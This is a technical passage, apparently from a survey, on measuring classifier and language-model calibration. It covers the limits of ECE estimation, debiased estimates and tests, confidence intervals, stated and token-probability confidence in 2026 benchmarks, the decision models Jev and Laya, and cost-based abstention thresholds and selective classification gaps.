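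If we draw 200 cases and the strips are narrow enough, almost certainly no two cases share one. An answer with confidence 0.8 has a true accuracy of either 0.9 or 0.7, with equal probability, so its overall chance of being right is 0.8, the same as if the classifier were calibrated. We therefore cannot distinguish the sample from one produced by a calibrated classifier, whatever we calculate from it. The same is true of ten million cases if the strips are made narrower.

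Smoothing the edges of the strips makes accuracy a continuous function of confidence, so assuming continuity alone is not enough. Even with continuity, any test that wrongly rejects calibrated classifiers at most 5% of the time will, at every sample size, miss some classifiers with a calibration error of 0.1 at least 95% of the time. On those classifiers, the test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting 5% of classifiers at random.

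*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) describes this result as holding even with infinite data. More precisely, no single sample size is large enough for every classifier. A large enough sample would reveal the swings in any one classifier of this kind, but the developer can't know in advance how large it has to be.

Real classifiers probably don't behave like this, and the assumptions that rescue estimation are ways of ruling it out. Lee and colleagues use Hölder smoothness, which limits how fast the calibration gap can change. If *r*(*c*) is accuracy minus confidence at confidence *c*, the basic form of the condition is

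$$|r(c_1) - r(c_2)| \le L\,|c_1 - c_2|^{s}, \qquad 0 < s \le 1$$

for some constants *L* and *s*. If both equal 1, the gap can only move from +0.1 to −0.1 over a stretch of the scale at least 0.2 wide. With 200 evenly spread scores, that stretch contains about 40 cases, enough to average over. For *s* = 1, the smallest error that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −0.4. Detecting an error half as large therefore takes nearly six times as many cases.

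Ciosek and colleagues assume a weaker condition, bounded variation. The total variation of a curve is the sum of all its rises and falls, which must not exceed a known limit. This allows sudden jumps but rules out endless zigzags. A curve that swings between 0.7 and 0.9 a hundred times has a total variation of at least 20. If accuracy never falls as confidence increases, the limit can be 1, because a curve that only rises from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1.

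That seems reasonable to expect of a trained classifier, though Ciosek and colleagues point out that no finite sample can verify it. Roelofs and colleagues rely on the same assumption and admit that it is not obvious how to prove it.

Ciosek and colleagues also showed how to ensure smoothness, rather than assume it, by adding a little random noise to every confidence score. The accuracy at each reported score is then an average over nearby original scores, so it cannot change abruptly. In their tests on film reviews, spam and images, noise on a scale of about 0.016 had almost no effect on AUROC. The resulting guarantee applies to the classifier with the noise, so the developer would have to deploy that version.

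Even then, guaranteeing a bound on calibration error takes a lot of data. The method estimates the accuracy curve on one part of the data, measures its distance from confidence on another, and adds a margin for possible estimation error. Ciosek and colleagues report that certifying calibration error to about 0.01 (0.02 elsewhere in the paper) takes roughly ten million cases, and they know of no method with guarantees that does better. The margin shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so extrapolating to 200 cases gives a margin of about 0.4 or more, which would make the bound nearly useless.

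An estimate from a smaller sample can still be good. In three of four artificial examples, ordinary binned ECE did about as well as the methods with guarantees. In the fourth, it failed completely, and its error did not shrink as the sample grew. A developer has no sure way to tell whether real data resembles the first three examples or the fourth.

### Debiased estimates

If chance inflates each gap by a predictable amount, one remedy is to subtract that amount. This is easier with squared gaps. Let *d* be the difference between the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) and the confidence of a single case. Lee and colleagues estimate the squared calibration error by

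$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\,\bar{d}_m^{\,2} - \frac{1}{|B_m|^2}\sum_{i \in B_m} d_i^{2}\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared gap in the bin, and the second estimates how large the squared gap would be by chance alone. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the two terms are equal on average, so the estimate averages zero.

With two bins, the debiased estimate of the squared calibration error is about −0.0005. A squared error cannot be negative, so the developer would report zero. With three bins, the estimate is 0.0006, which corresponds to a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.042 before the correction. But under perfect calibration this estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.0012, so chance alone could easily produce 0.0006. Debiasing removes the average effect of chance, but the estimate still varies from sample to sample and still misses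 errors that cancel within a bin.

Roelofs and colleagues instead propose choosing the number of bins automatically. Their method starts with a few equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The three bins in the example would break this rule because accuracy falls from 90% to 85% as mean confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.90. In simulations based on real image classifiers, the method's average bias was about 30% smaller than that of a debiased estimate. But the debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated classifiers. The choice therefore depends partly on how well calibrated the developer expects the classifier to be, which is what the developer is trying to measure.

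### Tests of perfect calibration

A developer can also ask whether the sample contains convincing evidence of any miscalibration at all. T-Cal, the method of Lee and colleagues, answers this with the debiased estimate:

1. Compute the estimate with 2 bins, then 4, 8 and so on, to look for both broad and narrow errors.
2. Simulate what each estimate would be under perfect calibration, by resampling the confidence scores and drawing right and wrong answers with those probabilities.
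3. Reject perfect calibration if any estimate is too large to be plausible, with a stricter cut-off to allow for the number of attempts.

Under the smoothness assumption, no test can detect smaller errors than this one can, up to a logarithmic factor. If the assumption fails, the test may miss errors, but its false alarm rate is still controlled.

A classifier with a lower ECE can show stronger evidence of miscalibration. Lee and colleagues recalibrated two image classifiers with the same method and tested both on 8,000 images. T-Cal rejected the hypothesis of calibration for the classifier with an ECE of 0.62% but not for the one with 1.13%. A developer who chose the classifier with the lower ECE would have picked the one with clear evidence of miscalibration.

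Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a miscalibrated classifier can easily pass when the sample is small. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that people may go on using a classifier that passes as if it were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That is reasonable after a test on 8,000 cases, but too lenient after a test on 200. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues with fewer than 500 cases, miscalibration had to exceed 10% before tests detected it reliably, and detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases.

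### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is more informative than a test because it also shows how large the error might be. Many researchers compute one with the bootstrap. They draw new samples with replacement from the original sample, compute the ECE of each, and report the range that covers, say, the middle 90%.

Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found that the bootstrap fails when the true error is small. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier shows some gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance in a sample of 100. The bootstrap treats the sample as the whole population, so it counts those gaps as real miscalibration. Each resample then adds chance gaps of its own. As a result, nearly all the resampled error estimates are too high, and the interval often excludes the true value of zero.

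The debiased estimate of the squared error varies much less from sample to sample when the true error is zero than when it is positive, so a single formula for the width of the confidence interval does not work. Sun and colleagues derive a formula for each case and include zero in the interval whenever the estimate is small enough to have come from a calibrated classifier. Their proof assumes smoothness and a growing sample, but they also tested small samples by simulating 1,000 datasets of 100 cases for each of a range of calibration errors, in three settings. Their 90% intervals were valid, while the bootstrap's coverage was well below 90% when the error was small. Two other resampling methods were also valid but gave wider intervals.

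The choice of interval can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5% for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease. The bootstrap interval ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which excludes zero and so would mean that the model is miscalibrated. Their own interval ran from 0 to 8.3%, so the model could be perfectly calibrated, or its confidence could typically be off by about eight percentage points. A hospital might treat those two possibilities very differently.

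### What an ECE from 200 cases supports

For the developer with 200 cases, separate intervals for the two groups are more useful than the single figure of 0.008. Standard 95% intervals for a proportion give:

| Group | Mean confidence | Accuracy in the sample | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 0.98 | 98.3% | 94% to almost 100% |
| Lower confidence | 0.86 | 87.5% | 78% to 94% |

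In the lower group, confidence could be anywhere from about eight points too low to eight points too high. These intervals cover only each group's average, so they would not reveal errors that cancel out within a group.

The sample can still rule out gross miscalibration. If a software bug had halved every score, the ECE would be 0.47, far more than chance could produce. 200 cases would probably also reveal the difference between Jev, with an ECE of 0.019, and the version of Laya discussed earlier, with 0.232. But they can't establish that a classifier with an ECE of 0.02 is better calibrated than one with 0.04, or that a small improvement after temperature scaling is real.

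A developer who reports the 0.008 should also report the number of cases, how they chose the bins, and the average ECE that a perfectly calibrated classifier would get with the same scores. A short simulation gives that average, which here is 0.019. Readers can then see that the sample shows no sign of miscalibration but could not have revealed an error of a few percentage points. A developer who only wants to know whether answers above the threshold are accurate enough can count the errors among them, which takes far fewer labels than certifying the calibration error.

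## Confidence figures from language models and decision models

The classifiers described so far have a fixed list of labels and compute a softmax value for each. Many developers now classify text with a general language model instead, by describing the task in a prompt and reading the answer from the reply. The reply, such as "billing", has no score attached. A developer who wants one can calculate it from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask the model how sure it is, or switch to a typed decision model, which returns a probability for every option the caller supplies. These figures can differ for the same answer, so developers have to test the calibration of whichever one they use.

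### Probabilities computed from a model's outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take its *T*-th root, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain. Phrasing also affects the probability, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "billing" and "the billing team", split its probability between them.

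Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) gave each option a single-token code, such as A or B, and told the model to reply with only the code. They took the model's next-token probabilities for the codes and rescaled them to add up to one. With Qwen3.8-27B, a language model with public weights, the codes typically accounted for 99.7% of the probability before rescaling, so the rescaling changed little.

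Some vendors don't reveal token probabilities. A developer can instead ask the model the same question several times and use the share of replies that agree as a confidence score, a method called self-consistency. This measure is coarse. With five replies to a yes/no question, the share can only be 60%, 80% or 100%.

### Confidence that a model states

A developer can ask any language model to give a confidence with its answer, typically from 0 to 100. But the model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing in that process ties it to the chance that the answer is right. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, objects that developers build fraud screening and moderation on such figures without validating them.

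Stated confidence can still be better calibrated than the alternatives. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven language models graded students' science answers from three datasets. The average ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for self-consistency with five replies and 0.235 for token probabilities. But none of the methods reliably gave correct grades higher confidence than incorrect ones. AUROC, averaged over the models in each size class, never exceeded 0.66 on any dataset, and among the larger models token probabilities did slightly better than stated confidence on two of the three datasets. About 86% of the stated and token-based figures were above 0.8, although the models graded only about three quarters of the answers correctly.

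Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the numbers that three open-weight models compute while processing a question. One pattern in these numbers tracked how often the model answers correctly, with a correlation of 0.80 in the model they describe most fully. Another tracked the model's stated confidence, and the two patterns were almost unrelated. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, similar patterns even pointed in opposite directions. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but does not use it when stating its confidence. The models they studied have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so this may not hold for the largest current ones.

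### Tests of stated confidence in 2026

ConfidenceBench (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions are split evenly among spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, stating a confidence on a scale where 25 meant a random guess.

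The main measure was the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875, on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Even a fairly accurate model can do this. For example, a model that always states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0.33.

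With 200 questions, a Brier score near 0.10 has a standard error of about 0.015. Repeating the questions three times reduces the randomness in a model's replies but adds no new questions. The sample is therefore large enough to show convincingly that Flash-Lite is worse than the leaders, but too small to distinguish GPT-5 at standard reasoning effort (0.117) from GPT-5 at high effort (0.121). Even the higher score at low effort (0.141) could be due to chance. The study also reports that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. This claim is weak because the model's Brier score equals the winner's to three decimals, and the Brier score does not measure calibration alone.

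Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, reported in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, and preregistered it by publishing their plan beforehand. They tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where accuracy was 58.6%, but nearly all were underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

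Different tests vary in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Each question gives a person's sex and minimum age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, which removes the main problem with small samples because nobody has to estimate accuracy by counting right answers. On the hardest questions, with a one-year margin, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. Underconfidence appeared as the questions got easier.

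| Models | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.168 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.732 |

The last column is a regression slope. It would be about 0 if a model's confidence followed difficulty perfectly, and about 1 if the model gave the same confidence whatever the margin, because accuracy would fall while confidence stayed the same. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people, and the simplest explanation is that confidence responds only partly to difficulty, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. The unknowable questions in ConfidenceBench are an exception. The best models gave a confidence of about 25% on these and were right more often than that, perhaps because some options were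 easier to guess than intended.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. Random matching gets a third of them right. Without any information about the source of the texts, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
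| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Of the six models Lee tested, the least accurate was the most confident. Within five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers, so the confidence score depended more on which model Lee asked than on whether the answer was right. Lee ran 1,081 sessions, but all of them used the same three texts. Running more sessions measures a model's response to those texts more precisely, but doesn't show how it would respond to others. Lee also chose texts that run against stereotype, such as having the youngest writer's text be the most formal, and presents the work as a case study. It shows that confidence scores can completely fail to indicate correctness on a task, but not how often this happens.

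### Jev and Laya

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. A request to Jev contains a "state", such as a customer's message, and one or more questions, each with a type that fixes the form of its answer. A choice question offers up to 255 options, a score question asks for a level on an ordered scale, and a yes/no question returns the probability of "yes". Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a request about a customer whose payouts kept failing. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle it, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund.

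*StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes two ways in which open-weight decision models produce such probabilities. Some have a prediction head, an extra component that computes a score for each option. Others use single-token codes, as Deußer and colleagues did with Qwen, so their native probabilities are a kind of token probability. TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, but Hume sent Jev 10,000 requests and inferred that it reads probabilities from the internal state of a pretrained language model.

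In announcing Jev, Almeida says that TypeSafe trained it by "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" and that all its answers come with calibrated probabilities. Almeida explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but this describes ranking, and it would also be true of a classifier whose scores were all half what they should be. Almeida also says that Jev can't hallucinate, which is true in the sense that it can only return an option from the caller's list, but that option can still be wrong.

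Jev also returns a separate "confidence" value for choice questions. According to Deußer and colleagues, TypeSafe's documentation computes it from the highest probability *p* and the number of options *K*:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{K p - 1}{K - 1}$$

The confidence figure is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With two options and a top probability of 0.75, it is 0.5. A developer who read 0.5 as the chance of a right answer would put that chance 25 percentage points below the model's own probability, so anyone checking Jev's calibration should use the probabilities.

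Convai Innovations publishes Laya, the open-weight family compared with Jev earlier. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) tested a version with 421 million parameters on 2,000 decisions about invoices, customer service, security alerts and the logs of AI agents. Its accuracy was 76.7%, and its mean confidence was 21.4 points lower. It was underconfident at every confidence level, so a single temperature of 0.47 removed most of the error, reducing ECE from 0.204 to 0.037 on held-out cases. Laya's developers had shipped it with temperatures between 1.25 and 1.98, which lowered its confidence further.

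"Accuracy" here means agreement with labels supplied by another language model. That model reproduced its own earlier answers only 73.5% of the time, so Laya matched the labels more often than the model that supplied them. The recalibrated figures predict agreement with the labelling model, which was sometimes wrong, as when it missed a duplicate invoice.

A model can return a probability for every option without being informative. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested two versions of Laya on choosing the better of two responses. All 18,006 replies from each version were valid, but accuracy was between 47% and 50%, no better than random guessing.

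### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets with 346,009 requests. They wrote one template for each dataset and fixed it before the evaluation. Calibration differed greatly between types of question:

| Question | Mean probability of "yes" | How often "yes" was right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among options | – | – | 0.028 |
| A single yes/no question | 0.465 | 0.518 | 0.052 |
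| Many yes/no questions about one text | 0.209 | 0.041 | 0.168 |

The choice figure pools 279,925 answers from 22 datasets, so its sampling error is negligible. For single yes/no questions, Jev's probabilities were somewhat low, so the default cut-off of 0.5 can miss cases where the answer is yes. On a small set of 116 prompts, Jev detected only half of the attempts to manipulate a language model, although its probabilities separated attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982). When a request asked about many labels at once, such as 28 emotions, Jev's probabilities implied five times as many "yes" answers as there were. Jev answers each question separately, so its probabilities don't reflect that usually only one or two emotions apply.

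The researchers also scored Qwen, a general language model, on the same requests, using a suitable prompt and its token probabilities. Jev, which is sold for its calibration, was more accurate on 27 of the 37 datasets and had a lower pooled ECE on choice questions, 0.028 against 0.063. But the average ECE per dataset, over the 33 with choice or yes/no questions, was 0.074 for Jev and 0.075 for Qwen, so the two were about equally well calibrated on that measure.

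*OmniDecisionBench* (2026) extends the comparison to images, with 45 datasets and 192,975 records. A newer version, Jev 1.14, had an average ECE of 4.5%, compared with 21% for Gemma 4 31B, a general model that accepts images. General models did better at grading on ordered scales and at locating objects. When the researchers turned the answer options into images and left the question as text, the error rate among Jev's most confident answers nearly tripled. The average gap between confidence and accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only that average would have missed the increase in errors.

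Temperature scaling made Jev's calibration worse in this benchmark. On choice questions it raised the ECE from 0.026 to 0.063, although it improved the log loss from 0.476 to 0.445. This is probably because a few confident mistakes dominate log loss, so the temperature that minimizes it lowers confidence even where the confidence was already accurate. The method helped on other data. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) found that Jev was right on only 44% of answers with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, and that a temperature fitted to 50 labelled messages cut the calibration error by a third.

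### Wording, order and consistency

A well-calibrated model can still give different answers when the same question is worded differently. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested this on 160 texts, each with three possible labels. They asked Jev and Qwen whether a label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to one. On average, the sum was off by 0.064 for Jev, 0.293 for Qwen's token probabilities and 0.122 for Qwen's stated probabilities. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities amounted to "no" on both questions.

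Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, or 0.38 per label. Exactly one label applies to each text, so the average per label should be a third. The difference shows, without any labelled data, that these probabilities are miscalibrated. Jev's probabilities of "yes" were too high here, but its single yes/no answers in the 37-dataset study were biased towards "no", so a developer can't correct both with the same adjustment.

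The order of the options can also change a model's answer. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put 1,700 difficult questions to Jev with the options in eight different orders. Accuracy stayed near 50%, varying by less than two points. But of the 855 questions that version 1.13 got right in the original order, it got 231 wrong at least once in the other seven. Repeating the questions in the original order changed far fewer answers. Brom and Weigang found that a single typing error could also overturn a decision that had a probability of 0.9999.

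### Why calibration varies between benchmarks

Jev's confidence was less reliable on some datasets than on the pooled data, where its ECE was 0.028. Its ECE was 0.279 on Emotion, a dataset of short texts with six possible labels, and 0.165 on AfriXNLI, which tests inference mainly in African languages. The pooled ECE can still be low because large datasets dominate it and errors in opposite directions can cancel, as they did for phone and dermatoscope photographs.

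In the evaluation of Jev, three datasets supplied 63% of the pooled choice answers. Jev was better calibrated where it was more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between accuracy and ECE. This resembles the LifeEval result, in which confidence falls on difficult tasks but by less than accuracy does. Wrong labels can also contribute to high ECE. The labels in Emotion come from hashtags, so some of Jev's apparent mistakes there may be correct.

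Molas therefore advises users to treat Jev's outputs as scores and to recalibrate them on their own labelled examples. For someone with a new task, the spread across datasets is more informative than the pooled figure. Eight of the 22 choice datasets had an ECE above 0.05, and users can't tell from the scores alone whether a new task will have an error that high.

Results on familiar benchmarks may also overstate a model's ability. TypeSafe lists arithmetic among Jev's weaknesses, but on MMLU, a well-known exam benchmark, Jev did better on subjects that require calculation (94.3%) than on the others (91.3%). Both open-weight models in the study did worse on the calculation subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev's training data included MMLU questions, though they can't confirm it. If so, Jev's high confidence on those questions was justified because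 it had been trained on them, which won't be true of a company's own documents.

### The case for reporting calibration

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that developers should publish a calibration figure with every benchmark result, and that reviewers should treat its absence as a flaw in the method. Calibration metrics need only a confidence score and a judgement of right or wrong for each case, and most benchmarks already provide both. They also argue that the incentives in training and benchmark scoring work against calibration. Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training them to follow instructions and please human raters tends to make calibration worse, as OpenAI documented for GPT-4. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

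The proposal is harder to apply to free text, where there may be many right answers and no agreed way to define confidence in an answer. The case is strong for multiple-choice questions and other tasks with checkable answers, provided that developers publish more than a single pooled ECE. A useful report would give results by dataset and question type, and name the kind of confidence measured. Cost doesn't justify omitting these results, at least for a model like Jev, since Deußer and colleagues paid less than $10 for all their requests. A customer's own test is also cheap, apart from the cost of labeling. Islam's test of 1,232 messages cost nine cents to run, but the messages came from a public dataset and were already labeled.

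## Rules for abstaining from uncertain predictions

The case for deployment also needs a confidence threshold that picks out answers accurate enough to use. A selective classifier answers only when its confidence *C* is at least the threshold *τ*. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(C \ge \tau) \qquad\qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P(\hat{Y} \ne Y \mid C \ge \tau)$$

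A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk as well. Plotting the risk at every coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. In the version of the 200-case example that splits the lower-confidence group in two, three points on the curve are:

| Threshold | Cases answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 120 | 60% | 2 | 1.7% |
| 0.86 | 160 | 80% | 8 | 5.0% |
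| 0.78 | 200 | 100% | 12 | 6.0% |

The curve shows the available combinations of risk and coverage. To choose one, the developer needs either an accuracy target or an idea of what errors and reviews cost.

### The threshold that follows from costs

The cost-based rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines for reading printed characters in the 1950s. Suppose an error costs *C*ₑ, a review costs *C*ᵣ, and reviewers make no mistakes. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*C*ₑ on average, while sending it to a reviewer costs *C*ᵣ. Accepting is cheaper when

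$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. For the 200 cases, with costs counted in reviews:

| Rule | Reviews | Errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0 | 12 | 240 |
| Threshold of 0.95 | 80 | 2 | 120 |
| Review everything | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Brom and Weigang prove that for a calibrated classifier, no other rule based only on confidence has a lower expected cost. The proof needs calibration because the formula treats the confidence score as *p*. Suppose the classifier had given the 80 lower-confidence cases a score of 0.96 instead of 0.86, and still got 70 of them right. All 200 cases would then pass the threshold and the cost would double to 240, which is worse than not using the classifier. If a bug had halved every score, no case would pass, and people would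 review all 200.

Brom and Weigang measured the effect on 1,000 requests in Portuguese, using an overconfident version of Laya. When an error counted as 10 reviews, the rule's average loss was 0.99 reviews per request. Reviewing everything gives a loss of exactly 1, so the classifier saved almost nothing. Temperature scaling lowered the loss to 0.79. When an error counted as 100 reviews, temperature scaling lowered the loss from 3.04 to 1.28, which was still worse than reviewing every request. A single temperature can get average confidence right but leave scores miscalibrated at the very top of the scale, where a threshold of 0.99 lies. Jev, which was better calibrated, had a loss of 0.248 per request when an error counted as 10 reviews.

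A developer with labelled cases can skip the formula and pick the threshold that gave the lowest loss on those cases. For Jev, this reduced the loss slightly, to 0.234. It did worse than the formula for a version of Laya trained further on similar requests, when each error counted as much as 100 reviews. The threshold picked this way gave a loss of 0.90 on new requests, compared with 0.59 for the formula, because the choice had depended on a handful of errors in the sample.

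Few developers know exactly how many reviews avoiding an error is worth, but they can calculate how many each rule requires. Compared with answering everything, the threshold of 0.95 adds 80 reviews and avoids 10 errors, or 8 reviews per error. Reviewing everything adds another 120 reviews and avoids the last 2 errors, or 60 reviews per error. The threshold is therefore the best of the three rules if avoiding an error is worth between 8 and 60 reviews. The upper figure is uncertain because one more error among those 120 cases would lower it to 40.

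Some developers choose the confidence threshold that maximizes the F1 score, which gives almost equal weight to accepting a wrong answer and reviewing a right one. For Jev in Portuguese, Brom and Weigang found that this threshold accepted 97.2% of requests, including 39 wrong answers, and sent only 14 right answers to review. It is a poor choice if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than reviewing a right one.

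### Choosing a threshold from labelled cases

Choosing a threshold from labelled data relies only on the order of the confidence scores. The developer sorts the cases by confidence and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases acceptable. Suppose a threshold of 0.95 accepts 120 cases with 2 errors. If a bug halved every score, a threshold of 0.475 would accept the same cases. The method therefore works without calibration, but it needs scores that tend to be higher for correct predictions than for errors. If every case had a confidence of 0.94, any threshold would accept either all of them or none.

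The ranking of answers can depend on which score the developer uses. Jev's separate "confidence" value ranks answers in the same order as its probabilities if every question has the same number of options. A probability of 0.8 becomes 0.6 with two options and 0.75 with five, so a single threshold on this value would be stricter for two-option questions. Laya's "confidence" measures how spread out the probabilities are, and with three or more options it can rank answers differently from the top probability.

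Rounding also removes the ranking among answers that round to the same score. Even the strictest threshold accepts every answer that Jev rounds to 1.00. In Portuguese, these answers cover 73% of the requests and have a selective risk of 0.55%. A developer who needed a risk of 0.1% could not get it from these scores.

A threshold that just meets the target in the sample may miss it on new cases, so guaranteeing the target takes more labels than this method suggests.

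### The gap to an ideal ranking

The best possible ranking would put every right answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real classifiers against this ideal. If overall accuracy is *a*, an ideal selective classifier makes no errors until its coverage reaches *a*, because it has enough right answers to fill that share. Beyond that point it has to accept wrong ones:

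$$\text{ideal}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \Delta(c) = \text{ideal}(c) - \text{accuracy}(c)$$

Here *c* is coverage, accuracy(*c*) is the accuracy of the answers given at that coverage, and Δ is the selective classification gap. In the example, *a* is 94%, so the ideal accuracy at 60% coverage is 100%. The classifier reaches 98.3%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. Abstaining on a random 40% of cases would leave accuracy at 94% and the gap at 6 points, so using confidence to choose those cases removes nearly three quarters of the gap. At 80% coverage the gap is 5 points, hardly better than the 6 points from random abstention.

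Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

- *Ambiguity* (Bayes): some inputs do not determine the label, so even the best classifier sometimes gets them wrong.
- *Limited capacity* (approx): the classifier is too simple to give the best possible answers.
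- *Ranking error* (rank): the classifier accepts cases it is likely to get wrong ahead of cases it is likely to get right.
- *Sampling noise* (stat): the developer measures the gap on a finite sample.
- *Everything else* (misc): mainly incomplete training and differences between the training data and the cases in use.

The terms overlap because a larger network may both give better answers and rank them better. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that this overlap makes it hard to say how much each term contributes.

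To define ranking error, let *η*(*x*) be the probability that the classifier's answer to input *x* is right. Ranking error is the average of *η* over the best possible choice of cases, minus its average over the cases that the classifier accepts:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = E[\eta(X) \mid \text{top share } c \text{ by } \eta\,] - E[\eta(X) \mid \text{accepted}]$$

If confidence equalled *η* for every input, ranking error would be zero, and *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) notes that softmax confidence would then be the best possible score for abstaining. Ordinary calibration is a much weaker condition. For example, the phone and dermatoscope photographs all had confidence 0.86, but the classifier got 9 of the 40 phone photographs wrong and only 1 of the 40 dermatoscope photographs. A developer who wants 80% coverage has to add 40 of these 80 photographs to the 120 already accepted, and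 can't use confidence to choose between them because it is the same for all 80. Picking at random gives about 7 errors in 160, or 4.4%. Picking the dermatoscope photographs gives 3, or 1.9%.

### Why rescaling does little

If a correction always gives higher corrected scores to cases with higher original scores, it doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the gap either. Temperature scaling always preserves the order when there are two labels, but it can change the order when there are more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one case has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first case ranks higher. At a temperature of 3, their confidences are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second case ranks higher.

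Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two cases change places only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, since the two cases stay swapped at temperatures beyond the crossing point. Their experiments are better evidence. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, reports the results for photographs with 100 possible labels, with the gap averaged over all coverage levels:

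| Network | Method | ECE | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Plain softmax | 0.142 | 0.086 |
| Small | Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| Small | Self-adaptive training | 0.116 | 0.081 |
| Small | Ensemble of five networks | 0.019 | 0.065 |
| ResNet-18 | Plain softmax | 0.052 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-18 | Self-adaptive training | 0.034 | 0.028 |
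| ResNet-18 | Ensemble of five networks | 0.026 | 0.026 |

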